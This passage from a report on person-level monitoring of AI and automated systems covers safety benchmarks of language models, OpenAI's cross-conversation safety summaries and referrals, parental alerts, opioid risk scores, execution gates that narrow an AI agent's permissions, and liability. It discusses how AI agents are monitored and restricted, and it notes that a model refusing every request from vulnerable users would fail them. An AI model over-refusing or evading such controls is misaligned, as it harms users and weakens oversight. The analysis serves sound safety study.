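The 18 models averaged 18.6 per cent for safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 63.8 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 31.9 per cent. By comparison, GPT-4 scored 99.18 per cent on a general safety test that In and colleagues cite. The models refused 43.1 per cent of harmful questions but only 9.9 per cent of harmful requests to act as an autonomous agent, for example by buying a product.

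Some models did better when they first listed what to avoid for the user and then used that list to reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5 per cent, and its helpfulness also rose. Across the 15 models that In and colleagues tested this way, average safety rose only from 21.3 to 28.0 per cent, and four models got worse.

A high U-SafeBench score doesn't guarantee good treatment of vulnerable users, because the helpfulness test uses only harmless profiles. A model could refuse every request from anyone with an illness or a conviction, serve everyone else, and score 100 per cent on both measures. Such a model would be useless to the people the benchmark is meant to protect. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark counts it as harmful to tell someone with an arson conviction how to start a fire quickly, or to order cocktail ingredients for someone with depression, but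 many people would consider it discriminatory to refuse these requests.

All 18 models are now old, and tests of newer models cover different risks. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests safety for children, found failure rates from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30 per cent of the prompts. On three prompts, all seven models failed. These rates can't be compared directly with U-SafeBench scores, but they show that newer models still differ greatly in how well they protect children.

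General safety scores are a poor measure of whether an assistant keeps track of a user's condition across conversations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because their providers' filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. There is no reason for a filter that checks only the prompt to block an order for beer, even when the user's condition makes drinking dangerous.

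### OpenAI's safety summaries

A benchmark can supply a complete profile, but a real assistant has to work out a user's circumstances from what the user has written, sometimes weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how ChatGPT does this for a few serious risks.

When a conversation contains signs of such a risk, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a safety summary, a short factual note about what the user said. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the summary is relevant, ChatGPT uses it when replying. ChatGPT may then refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create summaries and how long ChatGPT should use them.

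OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but does not say how long. This period corresponds to w in the gambling rule. If it were 30 days, a user who disclosed a plan to hurt someone and returned after 40 days with a related question would be treated like anyone else. A longer period would also affect people who had recovered, as GamProtect's does.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the gambler's message on 1 March would not prompt one unless he also seemed at risk of suicide or violence. ChatGPT's ordinary memory might retain what he wrote, but he can turn that memory off.

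Users can't turn off the safety features as they can memory and personalisation. OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the safety features may use limited context from earlier conversations even when those settings are off. Someone in danger therefore keeps the protection when they open a temporary chat. But people who want a fresh start can't get one, so the surveillance objection to joined records is relevant here too.

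The assistant presumably tracks a user's condition by account. If two sisters share an account, one sister's distress could affect the replies the other receives. A user who opens a second account or switches to another company's assistant starts without the old warnings.

OpenAI also uses patterns across conversations to enforce its rules. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff then review the conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can ban the user, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many were justified.

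In October, OpenAI announced further measures that depend on a user's history. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Because the pause depends on a count across conversations, testing a single conversation can't show whether it works.

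### What OpenAI's figures leave out

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented conversations and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved. The results for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May.

| Where the signs of risk appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
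| Across several conversations | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The post gives no starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. A relative improvement of 52 per cent would raise the share of safe responses to 91 per cent if it started at 60 per cent, but to only 30 per cent if it started at 20 per cent.

OpenAI has published starting rates before. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score on a test of mental health conversations rose from 0.273 in August 2025 to 0.926 in October. These figures show that the model improved greatly but still fell short on about 7 per cent of a difficult test.

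Even with starting rates, such tests would not show how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 explains that these tests use conversations close to the worst case, and that measurements of live use can show how common a problem is. The May post includes no such measurements for the summaries.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that about one in six got the lowest mark and the rest were perfect. The second would be much worse for users, because a summary that wrongly records a threat could affect every related conversation until it expires.

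The post gives no false alarm rate either, and false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings because the risks are rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of suicide or self-harm. Suppose a detector found 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. In a million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only 12 per cent of its flags would be right. OpenAI's actual detector may be much better.

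A false alarm that only makes ChatGPT more careful does far less harm than one that stops a benefit payment. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But a mistaken summary matters most when a request is ambiguous, as when a crime novelist asks about poisons. A more useful test would measure how often ChatGPT refuses such users because of a mistaken summary.

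### An outside test of parental alerts

The closest outside evaluation covers a different ChatGPT feature that also seems to depend on a user's history. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious danger. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, found these alerts unreliable.

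Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written by a member of the team, reports four alerts in the broader testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute suggests that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes.

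OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). After the tests, the company also disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. This delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler reports failures well after that period.

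If the institute is right, the alerts missed cases that could be recognized without any history. A single message from a teenager saying she is planning to end her life should set off an alert. A check on a user's history should supplement the check on each message, because a rule that requires a pattern doesn't protect someone who asks for help only once.

The testers used accounts registered to adults and wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the separate system that estimates users' ages never switched the accounts to the teenage version. A test that checked only the reply could have passed even though the user still lacked the protections meant for a 13-year-old. Constantin reports that OpenAI said at the end of October that it had strengthened its age estimates.

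### Studies that follow the users

None of these evaluations measured what later happened to a user. The people in Kempermann and colleagues' study and in U-SafeBench are invented, and the users in the mental health tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 are simulated, so none of them can come to harm. Adding context changed how a reply was judged, but it is unknown whether better-scoring replies lead to better outcomes.

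Some researchers have instead measured users' state directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, recorded participants' loneliness, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and whether their use had become compulsive. Its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to compare text with two styles of voice, and personal conversations with other tasks. Participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data, so researchers could examine the conversations alongside changes in the person, which a benchmark or questionnaire alone does not allow.

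Results can depend on when a study measures its participants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked people either to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. A two-week study would have reported a change that didn't last, and even three weeks is short for someone who uses a companion for years.

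*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice. How intensively people used a chatbot at the first survey had almost no direct association with their well-being at the second, after controlling for their earlier well-being (coefficient −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). But the paper reports an indirect link, in which sustained companionship predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. An evaluator who read only the chatbot's replies would have no evidence of this, because the lost contact happens outside the conversation.

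That analysis covers only people who were still using a chatbot at the second survey. It leaves out anyone who had stopped, whether because the chatbot had upset them or because they no longer needed it. A person-level study would need to keep following people after they stop using the chatbot, much as a monitor needs to keep an obligation open after an agent closes its task.

Studies of this kind are better suited to common problems, such as loneliness, than to rare emergencies. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicide or self-harm in a given week, a study of 1,000 typical users would include only one or two such people, too few to show whether changing the assistant's replies had helped.

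## Responding to a violation and assigning responsibility

A monitor's verdict helps only if someone acts on it. The five main responses to a violation differ in who bears the burden of a false alarm.

| Response | For the nodule patient | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn someone | A nurse gets a message that she has no scan booked | The nurse's time |
| Pause one system | The scheduler may not release her slot | Another patient can't use the slot |
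| Pause every system for her | No automated system acts on her case | Her other bookings and approvals stop too |
| Hand over to a human | A nurse takes charge of getting the scan done | More of the nurse's time |
| Restrict the person | The clinic refuses her other appointments until she has the scan | She goes without care she needs |

A warning is the easiest response, but people often ignore warnings. If staff know which system is causing the trouble, they can pause only that one. Otherwise they can pause every system, but this can hurt the person the pause is meant to protect. If an agency pauses all the software that handles a claimant's case, for example, her benefit payments stop too. A pause should therefore block changes that could harm her, such as ending a payment, and let everything else continue. When the systems have different owners, each owner has to agree in advance to obey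 a pause signal, and the signal itself reveals that something is wrong.

### Why restricting the person is different

A hospital can switch off a scheduling program for any reason, because distrusting a program doesn't wrong it. Taking away someone's medicine, account or income requires a justification about that person. A violation often doesn't provide one, because it shows that the person is at risk, and they may have done nothing to cause the risk.

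Restricting the affected person can also make the record misleading. Suppose a monitor flags a patient whose prescribed opioids exceed a limit, and pharmacies then refuse to serve her. The total in her trace falls, so the property holds again. If she now buys pills from a dealer, she is in more danger than before, but the trace doesn't include those pills.

This could be only a difference of degree, since a long pause on a prescribing system leaves a patient without medicine just as a refusal does, and some restrictions plainly protect people. A pharmacist should refuse sildenafil to a man who takes nitrates, and GamProtect closes the accounts of customers who have disclosed a gambling problem. But in both examples the evidence is about the individual, and the restriction removes what would cause the harm. A risk score usually shows only that someone resembles other people who came to harm.

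Before restricting anyone, an organisation should have evidence about that person and hear their side, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The restriction needs an end date and a way to appeal to someone who can lift it. It shouldn't leave the person's original need unmet.

### Narrowing an agent's permissions for one patient

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to plan how they would pause or retire a faulty AI tool in an emergency. Doing so stops the tool for every patient, which is excessive when only one is at risk.

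Liu and Liu propose a narrower control, with four levels of authority that can differ from patient to patient. For the nodule patient's scheduler, the levels might be:

| Level | What the scheduler may do for her |
|---|---|
| Delegated execution | Hold, move and release slots |
| Restricted execution | Hold slots and send messages, but not release a slot |
| Recommendation only | Suggest slots to a clerk, who decides |
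| Human control | Nothing, because a clerk does the booking |

An execution gate, a program between the agent and its tools, enforces the current level. Suppose the insurer's closure on day 36 moves the patient to restricted execution. When the scheduler tries to release her slot on day 37, the gate looks up her level, blocks the command and records the reason. The scheduler continues as usual for everyone else.

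The agent's permissions narrow automatically when a condition the hospital set in advance is met, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert. A serious danger can move the agent straight to human control. The agent can't raise its own level of authority, and an improved test result doesn't raise it either. A clinician has to restore it explicitly, for stated tasks and a stated period.

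Liu and Liu want monitoring to continue at every level, with deadline checks, records and alarms still working when the agent's authority is reduced or ended. The agent may also have been sending the reminders, and switching it off completely would stop them. They also want patients to be able to request a human review or withdraw permission for certain actions without relying on the agent.

The design is untested, and the gate controls only systems whose owners have installed it. The hospital could have used it to keep the nodule patient's slot, but couldn't have stopped the insurer from closing her request.

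### When a handover counts

Sending an alert to a clinician does not complete a handover. In the US trial of follow-up for possible cancer, only 11 per cent of emails about confirmed delays led to follow-up. If a hospital counted each email as a transfer of responsibility, the person first responsible would stop work before the next person had started, and the response would create a new gap in the patient's follow-up.

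Liu and Liu count a handover as complete only when the receiving clinician has worked out what happened to the patient and accepted responsibility for what remains to be done. Until then, the original service is still responsible. A named person should accept responsibility, because a message to a team's shared inbox can be acknowledged without anyone intending to act on it.

For the nodule patient, a handover might go as follows:

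- At 09:00 the monitor reports that her approval has lapsed, and the gate restricts the scheduler.
- At 09:05 nurse A receives a summary of what the systems did, what is uncertain, what is still due and why the scheduler's authority has changed.
- At 11:05 nurse A has not accepted, so the summary goes to nurse B.
- At 11:20 nurse B finds that the insurer still needs the radiologist's report, and accepts the case.

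The step at 11:20 takes longer than clicking "accept", but it protects against errors in the record. An agent may have written part of that record. A nurse who relied on the agent's note that approval was pending would think there was nothing to do.

If nobody accepts the alarm, Liu and Liu would send it to a backup service and keep the agent restricted. A patient who is getting worse would go straight to urgent care. This suits a hospital with staff on call, but a small clinic may have nobody available over the weekend.

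Organisations therefore need a default for the waiting period, and a sensible one is to risk the mistake that is easier to correct. An agency that pays a benefit for an extra week can recover the money, but an evicted tenant may not get her home back. A man can wait until morning for sildenafil, but a patient who has taken opioids for years may not be able to wait, because sudden changes in dose can cause withdrawal and raise the risk of suicide. A few days' supply may be safer for her than a refusal.

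Restricting an agent can also cause harm when no clinician is available, because the patient may have no other help. Liu and Liu would compare each restriction with the care the patient could realistically get, though they don't accept a staff shortage as a reason to give an agent unlimited autonomy.

### A warning from prescription monitoring

Nearly every US state keeps a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. The database is a person-level trace because it combines a patient's prescriptions from different prescribers and pharmacies. A doctor can use it to see that a patient already gets opioids elsewhere, which one clinic's records may not show.

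NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns a patient's prescription record into scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. Each patient gets separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. According to the company, the last digit is the number of current prescriptions, and the first two reflect the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the strength of the drugs and any overlap between prescriptions. Another score, the Overdose Risk Score (ORS), compares the patient's record with the records of people who died of unintentional overdoses.

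Patients often bear the consequences of the response. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain before a hip replacement when she visited an Indiana hospital in August 2022. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." The article also cites a warning from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that prescription data had led practices to dismiss patients.

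Some patients may get high scores because of how their care is organised. Medscape Medical News (2025) reports concerns that a group practice can look like several prescribers, and that people with complex conditions are at a disadvantage because they see several specialists. Counting practices instead of prescribers would solve the first problem but not the second.

Doctors and advocates still say that government rules leave some people with chronic pain without the relief they need (Olinger, 2026, *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say*). These accounts show that patients are refused treatment, but not how many, or how often a score was the reason.

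### How accurate the scores are

*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* points out that researchers have validated few such tools. Bamboo Health cites a peer-reviewed study to support its narcotics score. *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the study found the scores 86.5 per cent accurate at identifying patients with a low risk of misuse. That figure doesn't measure how many patients with high scores are wrongly flagged, which matters most to someone like Amirault.

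In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the ORS from the company's published description, using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. The company had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four flagged people had the outcome. The rebuilt models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32.

The comparison is imperfect because Bamboo Health's model used overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to use treatment for opioid addiction or diagnoses of opioid-related harm. They claim only that outsiders can't find out why the results differ, not that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

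Even if the company's figure is correct, it may not apply to ordinary patients. The company trained the model on about 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 who had not. Its reported results imply that the model detected about 57 per cent of the deaths. If it was tested on a similar mix, it flagged about 2,870 people who died and 960 who didn't, which gives the precision of 0.75. If only 500 of the patients had died and the error rates were the same, the model would flag about 287 who died and still 960 who didn't, so its precision would fall to 0.23.

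Bamboo Health says that the ORS does not predict overdose deaths, that nobody should use NarxCare as the sole reason to give or refuse medication, and that the decision remains with the provider. These instructions are reasonable, but a busy pharmacist can ignore them. The same score may also affect a patient more than once. As the petition article points out, a pharmacy or insurer can still refuse after a doctor has agreed to prescribe. If all three rely on the score, the failure is systemic, because one error can cause three refusals.

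A refused patient also has little basis for contesting the decision. Patients can't access NarxCare, although they can request their state's data and have errors corrected. Bamboo Health advises them to talk to their provider or contact the state's database administrator or medical board. But a patient whose record is accurate has no error to correct, even if the score makes an ordinary illness look suspicious. *Automated opioid risk scores* calls this kind of opacity a source of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source of knowledge. Clinicians may give a patient's account of her pain less weight than a score that neither they nor she can explain.

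### What happened to prescribing and deaths

Monitoring can change what doctors prescribe. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* reports a randomised trial in San Diego County of 826 clinicians who had prescribed to 167 people who later died of an overdose. Among clinicians who got a letter about the death, the amount of opioids dispensed fell by 9.7 per cent over up to three months. In South Korea, however, *Impact of the Narcotics Information Management System on Opioid Use Among Outpatients* compared trends before and after national monitoring began and found no significant improvement on four measures over 32 months.

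Less prescribing does not necessarily lead to fewer deaths. Strong US state rules that require prescribers to check prescription databases were not associated with overdose deaths in an analysis of trends over time, and were associated with more deaths in a comparison between states.

The best evidence about a risk score comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), whose own tool, STORM, estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. In 2018 the VHA required teams of clinicians to review the cases of patients in the top 1 per cent of risk. It then extended the requirement to the top 5 per cent, at different times in randomly chosen medical centres. Researchers could therefore compare 44,042 high-risk patients who fell between the two cut-offs, before and after the requirement reached them.

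After adjustment for time and other differences, the odds of death within about four months were 22 per cent lower under the requirement (odds ratio 0.78, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). Recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events did not change significantly. The result on deaths is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak because the researchers added that outcome after the trial had started. The unadjusted death rates were almost equal, at 6.7 and 6.9 per cent.

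A second analysis of the same trial found the opposite for patients newly diagnosed with opioid addiction. Among these 28,251 patients, the requirement was associated with 74 per cent higher odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.06 to 2.87). For those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none after it, the odds were almost six times as high, though the interval ran from 1.85 to 18.58. Rastegar, a physician who commented on the analysis, suggested that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and that these patients had too little support.

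The second result doesn't prove that stopping opioids killed people. A case review can itself lead to a diagnosis or the end of a prescription, so the patients in these groups who were under the requirement may have differed from those who weren't. Still, a response that helps patients on average could be dangerous for some.

A monitor can guard against that by treating the response as another event in the patient's trace. For example, it could check that whenever a clinician stops a long-term opioid, somebody contacts the patient within a week:

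□(stopped → ◇≤7d contacted)

Researchers would also need to measure what happens to patients. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial that prompts clinicians when a model predicts an elevated risk of overdose. The trial's primary outcome is a score for three prescribing practices. A better score would show that clinicians had responded, but not that their patients were safer or in less pain.

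### How many alarms a clinician can handle

The cancer follow-up triggers flagged only about one patient per clinician every 19 working days. A hospital that checked many properties every day could produce far more alarms. If each clinician has N patients and the monitor checks m properties for each, the expected number of alerts per clinician per day is

N × m × (v × s + (1 − v) × f),

where v is the chance that a check meets a real violation, s is the share of violations the monitor detects, and f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no violation.

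Suppose a clinician has 1,600 patients and the monitor checks 20 properties for each patient daily, for a total of 32,000 checks a day. If a new violation is present in one check in 20,000, there are 1.6 real violations a day, or 400 in a year of 250 working days. The next table compares three invented settings for the monitor, assuming each alert takes five minutes to review.

| Setting | Violations detected | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Review time a day | Found in a year if the clinician reviews every alert | Found in a year with 30 minutes a day |
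|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 33.5 | 2 h 48 min | 380 | 68 |
| Middle | 80% | 1 in 5,000 | 7.7 | 38 min | 320 | 250 |
| Strict | 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 1.4 | 7 min | 200 | 200 |

If clinicians had time to review every alert, the sensitive setting would be best, because the middle one misses 60 more violations a year. But a clinician with 30 minutes a day can review only six alerts. If she reviews them in no particular order, she finds 68 violations a year with the sensitive setting and 250 with the middle one. A monitor that detects more violations can therefore protect fewer people, unless it also ranks the alerts well or the hospital adds staff.

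The VHA ran into this limit when it extended required case reviews to the top 5 per cent. The extra work strained staff, and only 29.8 per cent of the newly covered patients had a recorded review.

Liu and Liu recommend that a hospital in this position give its agents less to do, or add supervisors, instead of silencing safety alarms. This is sound advice when the agents cause the violations, but it doesn't help with violations that would occur anyway. The hospital has to choose which of those to miss. Before choosing, it can reduce the workload by combining alerts about the same patient and having a clerk handle missing records.

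### Who answers when every system followed its rules

The four systems involved in the nodule patient's case all did what their owners intended. If she turns out to have cancer, she may want to know who is responsible for the delay. Some laws start from the system and others from its effect on a person.

| Law | When it applies | Who has to answer | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system falls into a regulated class | Its provider and the organisation that uses it | Partly in force |
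| US device regulation | Software counts as a medical device | Mainly the manufacturer | In force, but NarxCare's status is disputed |
| EU data protection law, after SCHUFA | Someone relies heavily on an automated score | The company that calculates the score | In force |
| Britain's Consumer Duty | A financial firm can influence a customer's outcome | Each firm, for its own part | In force |

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules for sensitive uses listed in the Act now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, with only one,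 on quality management, published by October.

The Act classifies systems partly by the harm they could do to people, and it gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. But each provider demonstrates compliance for its own product, so four compliant products could still leave the nodule patient without a scan.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative tools fall outside its authority, probably including the patient's scheduler and reminder service. The FDA also relies heavily on checks before sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from these checks, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale.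 Even when such a check shows that a product detects nodules, it can't show whether anyone follows them up.

NarxCare's regulatory status depends on what its scores do. Bamboo Health told Medscape that Congress had excluded software like NarxCare from FDA oversight. Wang and colleagues reply that FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a condition as a device. The company's statement that the ORS doesn't predict overdoses is therefore legally useful as well as a caution to doctors. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) describes a petition to have NarxCare classified as a device. The FDA's list of petitions shows a response to it in July 2023 and a second petition, filed in March 2025, to regulate NarxCare as a medical device.

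### Laws that start from the effect on the person

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar defence in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision.

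The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender might not be able to explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. In a February 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a decision used their data.

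The ruling doesn't ban scores, because the law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, such as with explicit consent. It isn't binding in the United States, but under the same reasoning, Bamboo Health couldn't settle the matter by saying the decision remains with the provider. It would matter how often providers refuse patients because of the score, and a court could investigate that by comparing similar patients with higher and lower scores.

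Unlike the SCHUFA case, the nodule patient's case involved no score or refusal; she lost her scan because of a missing reply. Britain's Consumer Duty is closer to her problem. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get. Since July 2024, the duty has also covered older products that are no longer on sale.

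If a similar duty applied to the patient's insurer, following its own rules would not be a complete defence, because the insurer could foresee that some requests would go unanswered and that closing them could delay a scan. But the duty makes each firm responsible for its own part, so the hospital and the insurer could still disagree about whose part failed. The duty is also vaguer than a technical standard, so it is harder for a firm to know in advance whether it has done enough. The regulator chose not to let customers sue firms for breaching the duty, though customers can complain to an ombudsman.

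### One owner or shared liability

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals make named people accountable for each AI tool. This is useful when a tool fails, but the nodule patient could have four tools, each with a diligent owner, and still have nobody responsible for her scan. Hospitals could instead make one person responsible for the patient's outcome, such as a nurse who must make sure the scan happens.

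One argument for a single owner is that it would have a stronger financial incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a shared alert would cost £10,000 and prevent £30,000 of harm. If four companies each expect to pay a quarter of any damages, each would save only £7,500 by buying the alert, so none would buy it alone. A company that expected to pay all the damages would save £30,000, so it would buy the alert. The four companies could split the cost, but someone would have to organise that.

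But an owner who answers for everything that happens to a patient has a reason to avoid risky patients. In prescription monitoring, for example, KFF Health News reports that some chronic pain doctors say data systems flagged them and that they then lost their licences and faced prosecution. A doctor who fears this can protect herself by refusing patients with high scores. An owner may also lack the power to fix the problem, as when a hospital nurse can't make an insurer approve a scan.

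Shared liability avoids putting all the blame on one person, and it gives every company some reason to prevent harm. But each company can blame the others while the patient waits. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to show that someone owed her a duty and that the delay made her condition worse, which is hard when the evidence is spread across several companies' records.

The two approaches can work together if they cover different responsibilities. A named owner would be responsible for responding to the alarm in time and would have the power to stop a system from making the patient's position worse, but would not be liable merely because the patient became ill. The companies would be jointly liable for harm caused by gaps between their systems, so the patient could claim the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves.

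This would need new contracts or legislation in many places. Liu and Liu point out that naming someone as the owner of an obligation doesn't settle who is legally liable. If a hospital names a nurse as owner without changing its contract with the insurer, she gets the blame for a missed scan she had no way to prevent.

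## Testing whether person-level checks find more harm

A hospital that links its records to an insurer's and pays a nurse to respond to alarms from person-level checks needs to know whether those checks find more harm than agent-level ones. It can find out directly by running both kinds of check on the same patients, using a separate method to determine who was harmed, and counting how many of those people each kind found. If different hospitals used different checks, differences in patients' health or record quality could explain the result.

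### Making the comparison fair

An agent-level evaluation usually produces a result for a system, such as an error rate, but this comparison needs a result for each patient. Researchers can get one by applying each system's tests to every output it produced for that patient. If any output fails, the agent-level checks count as having flagged that patient. They would not have flagged the nodule patient, because all four systems involved in her care passed.

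Person-level monitors should be compared with the strongest agent-level tests available, including joint tests of systems that exchange requests. If a monitor outperforms only weak tests, it may be finding harms that better tests would also find. The researchers should also report what each approach finds when both raise the same number of alarms, since a monitor that flagged every patient would find everyone who was harmed.

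Even a careful comparison on live systems undervalues testing because it counts each person a monitor flags but not the patients protected when a test exposes a fault before launch.

### Why harm needs its own definition

If the researchers defined harm as having no scan by day 90, the result would be certain before the study began, because the monitor checks exactly that condition and, with complete records, would find every harmed patient. The definition would also count a woman scanned on day 95 as harmed even if her nodule was harmless and the delay left her no worse off. It would miss a woman scanned on day 60 whose cancer is growing untreated because nobody read the result. Defining harm as a faulty output would favour the agent-level checks in the same way.

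A better method is to have clinicians read each patient's whole history, including later diagnoses, without knowing what either check reported. They judge whether the patient ended up worse off than she would have with adequate care. The clinicians also need sources outside the monitor's trace, such as a cancer registry or an interview with the patient, because a missing record could otherwise mislead both them and the monitor.

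The reviewers should separately count people who were at risk but escaped harm, because an alarm about them is not a false alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 patients each have a nodule that needs a repeat scan, and reviewers find that 200 of them came to harm. Agent-level checks found 60 of the 200, the person-level monitor found 130, and both found the same 45.

| Harmed patients | Monitor found them | Monitor missed them | Total |
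|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-level checks found them | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Agent-level checks missed them | 85 | 55 | 140 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The monitor found 130 − 45 = 85 people whom the agent-level checks missed. The agent-level checks found 60 − 45 = 15 whom the monitor missed. Together they found 60 + 130 − 45 = 145 people, so both missed the remaining 200 − 145 = 55.

A hospital that replaced its agent-level checks with the monitor would miss the 15 cases that only those checks caught. One of them might be a man who had a stroke and whose discharge summary had wrongly told him to stop his blood thinner. The monitor would report nothing because he had his scan on time.

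If the monitor also raised 400 false alarms, its precision was

130 / (130 + 400) ≈ 25 per cent.

Reviewing all 530 alarms at five minutes each would take about 44 hours, or half an hour for each of the 85 additional people. That is little staff time. It may matter more that the hospital troubled 400 people needlessly and linked the records of all 10,000.

Precision also depends on how the researchers count people who were at risk but unharmed. Suppose the monitor flagged another 300 patients who had missed a scan they needed and whose nodules proved harmless. Its precision would be 52 per cent if those alarms counted as correct and 16 per cent if they counted as false. The researchers should decide how to count these patients before they know the results.

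They should also count the separate causes of the additional harm. If 60 of the 85 additional people were harmed because the scheduler never answered the insurer, one repair would protect future patients like them, and a joint test could confirm that it works. The monitor would have been valuable for finding that fault, but after the repair its benefit would come from catching cases like the other 25.

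The 55 people missed by both checks are the hardest to count. Reading all 10,000 records at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Reviewers could save time by reading every flagged record and a random sample of the rest. But if about 9,450 patients have no flag and 55 of them were harmed, a sample of 1,000 would include about six of the 55. If reviewers found six, the true number of harmed patients without a flag could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 120.

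A statistical shortcut estimates the total from the overlap between the two checks:

60 × 130 / 45 ≈ 173.

That implies both checks missed 28 people, about half the true number. The formula assumes the checks miss people independently, and the failure matrix gives good reason to doubt such assumptions. For example, both checks may miss patients with sparse records.

### Whether the warning came in time

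Finding a harmed patient is of little use to her if the alarm comes too late. For each patient, the reviewers can estimate the last day, L, on which a completed response would still have prevented the harm. If the alarm came on day A and the response takes R days, the warning was in time when

A + R ≤ L.

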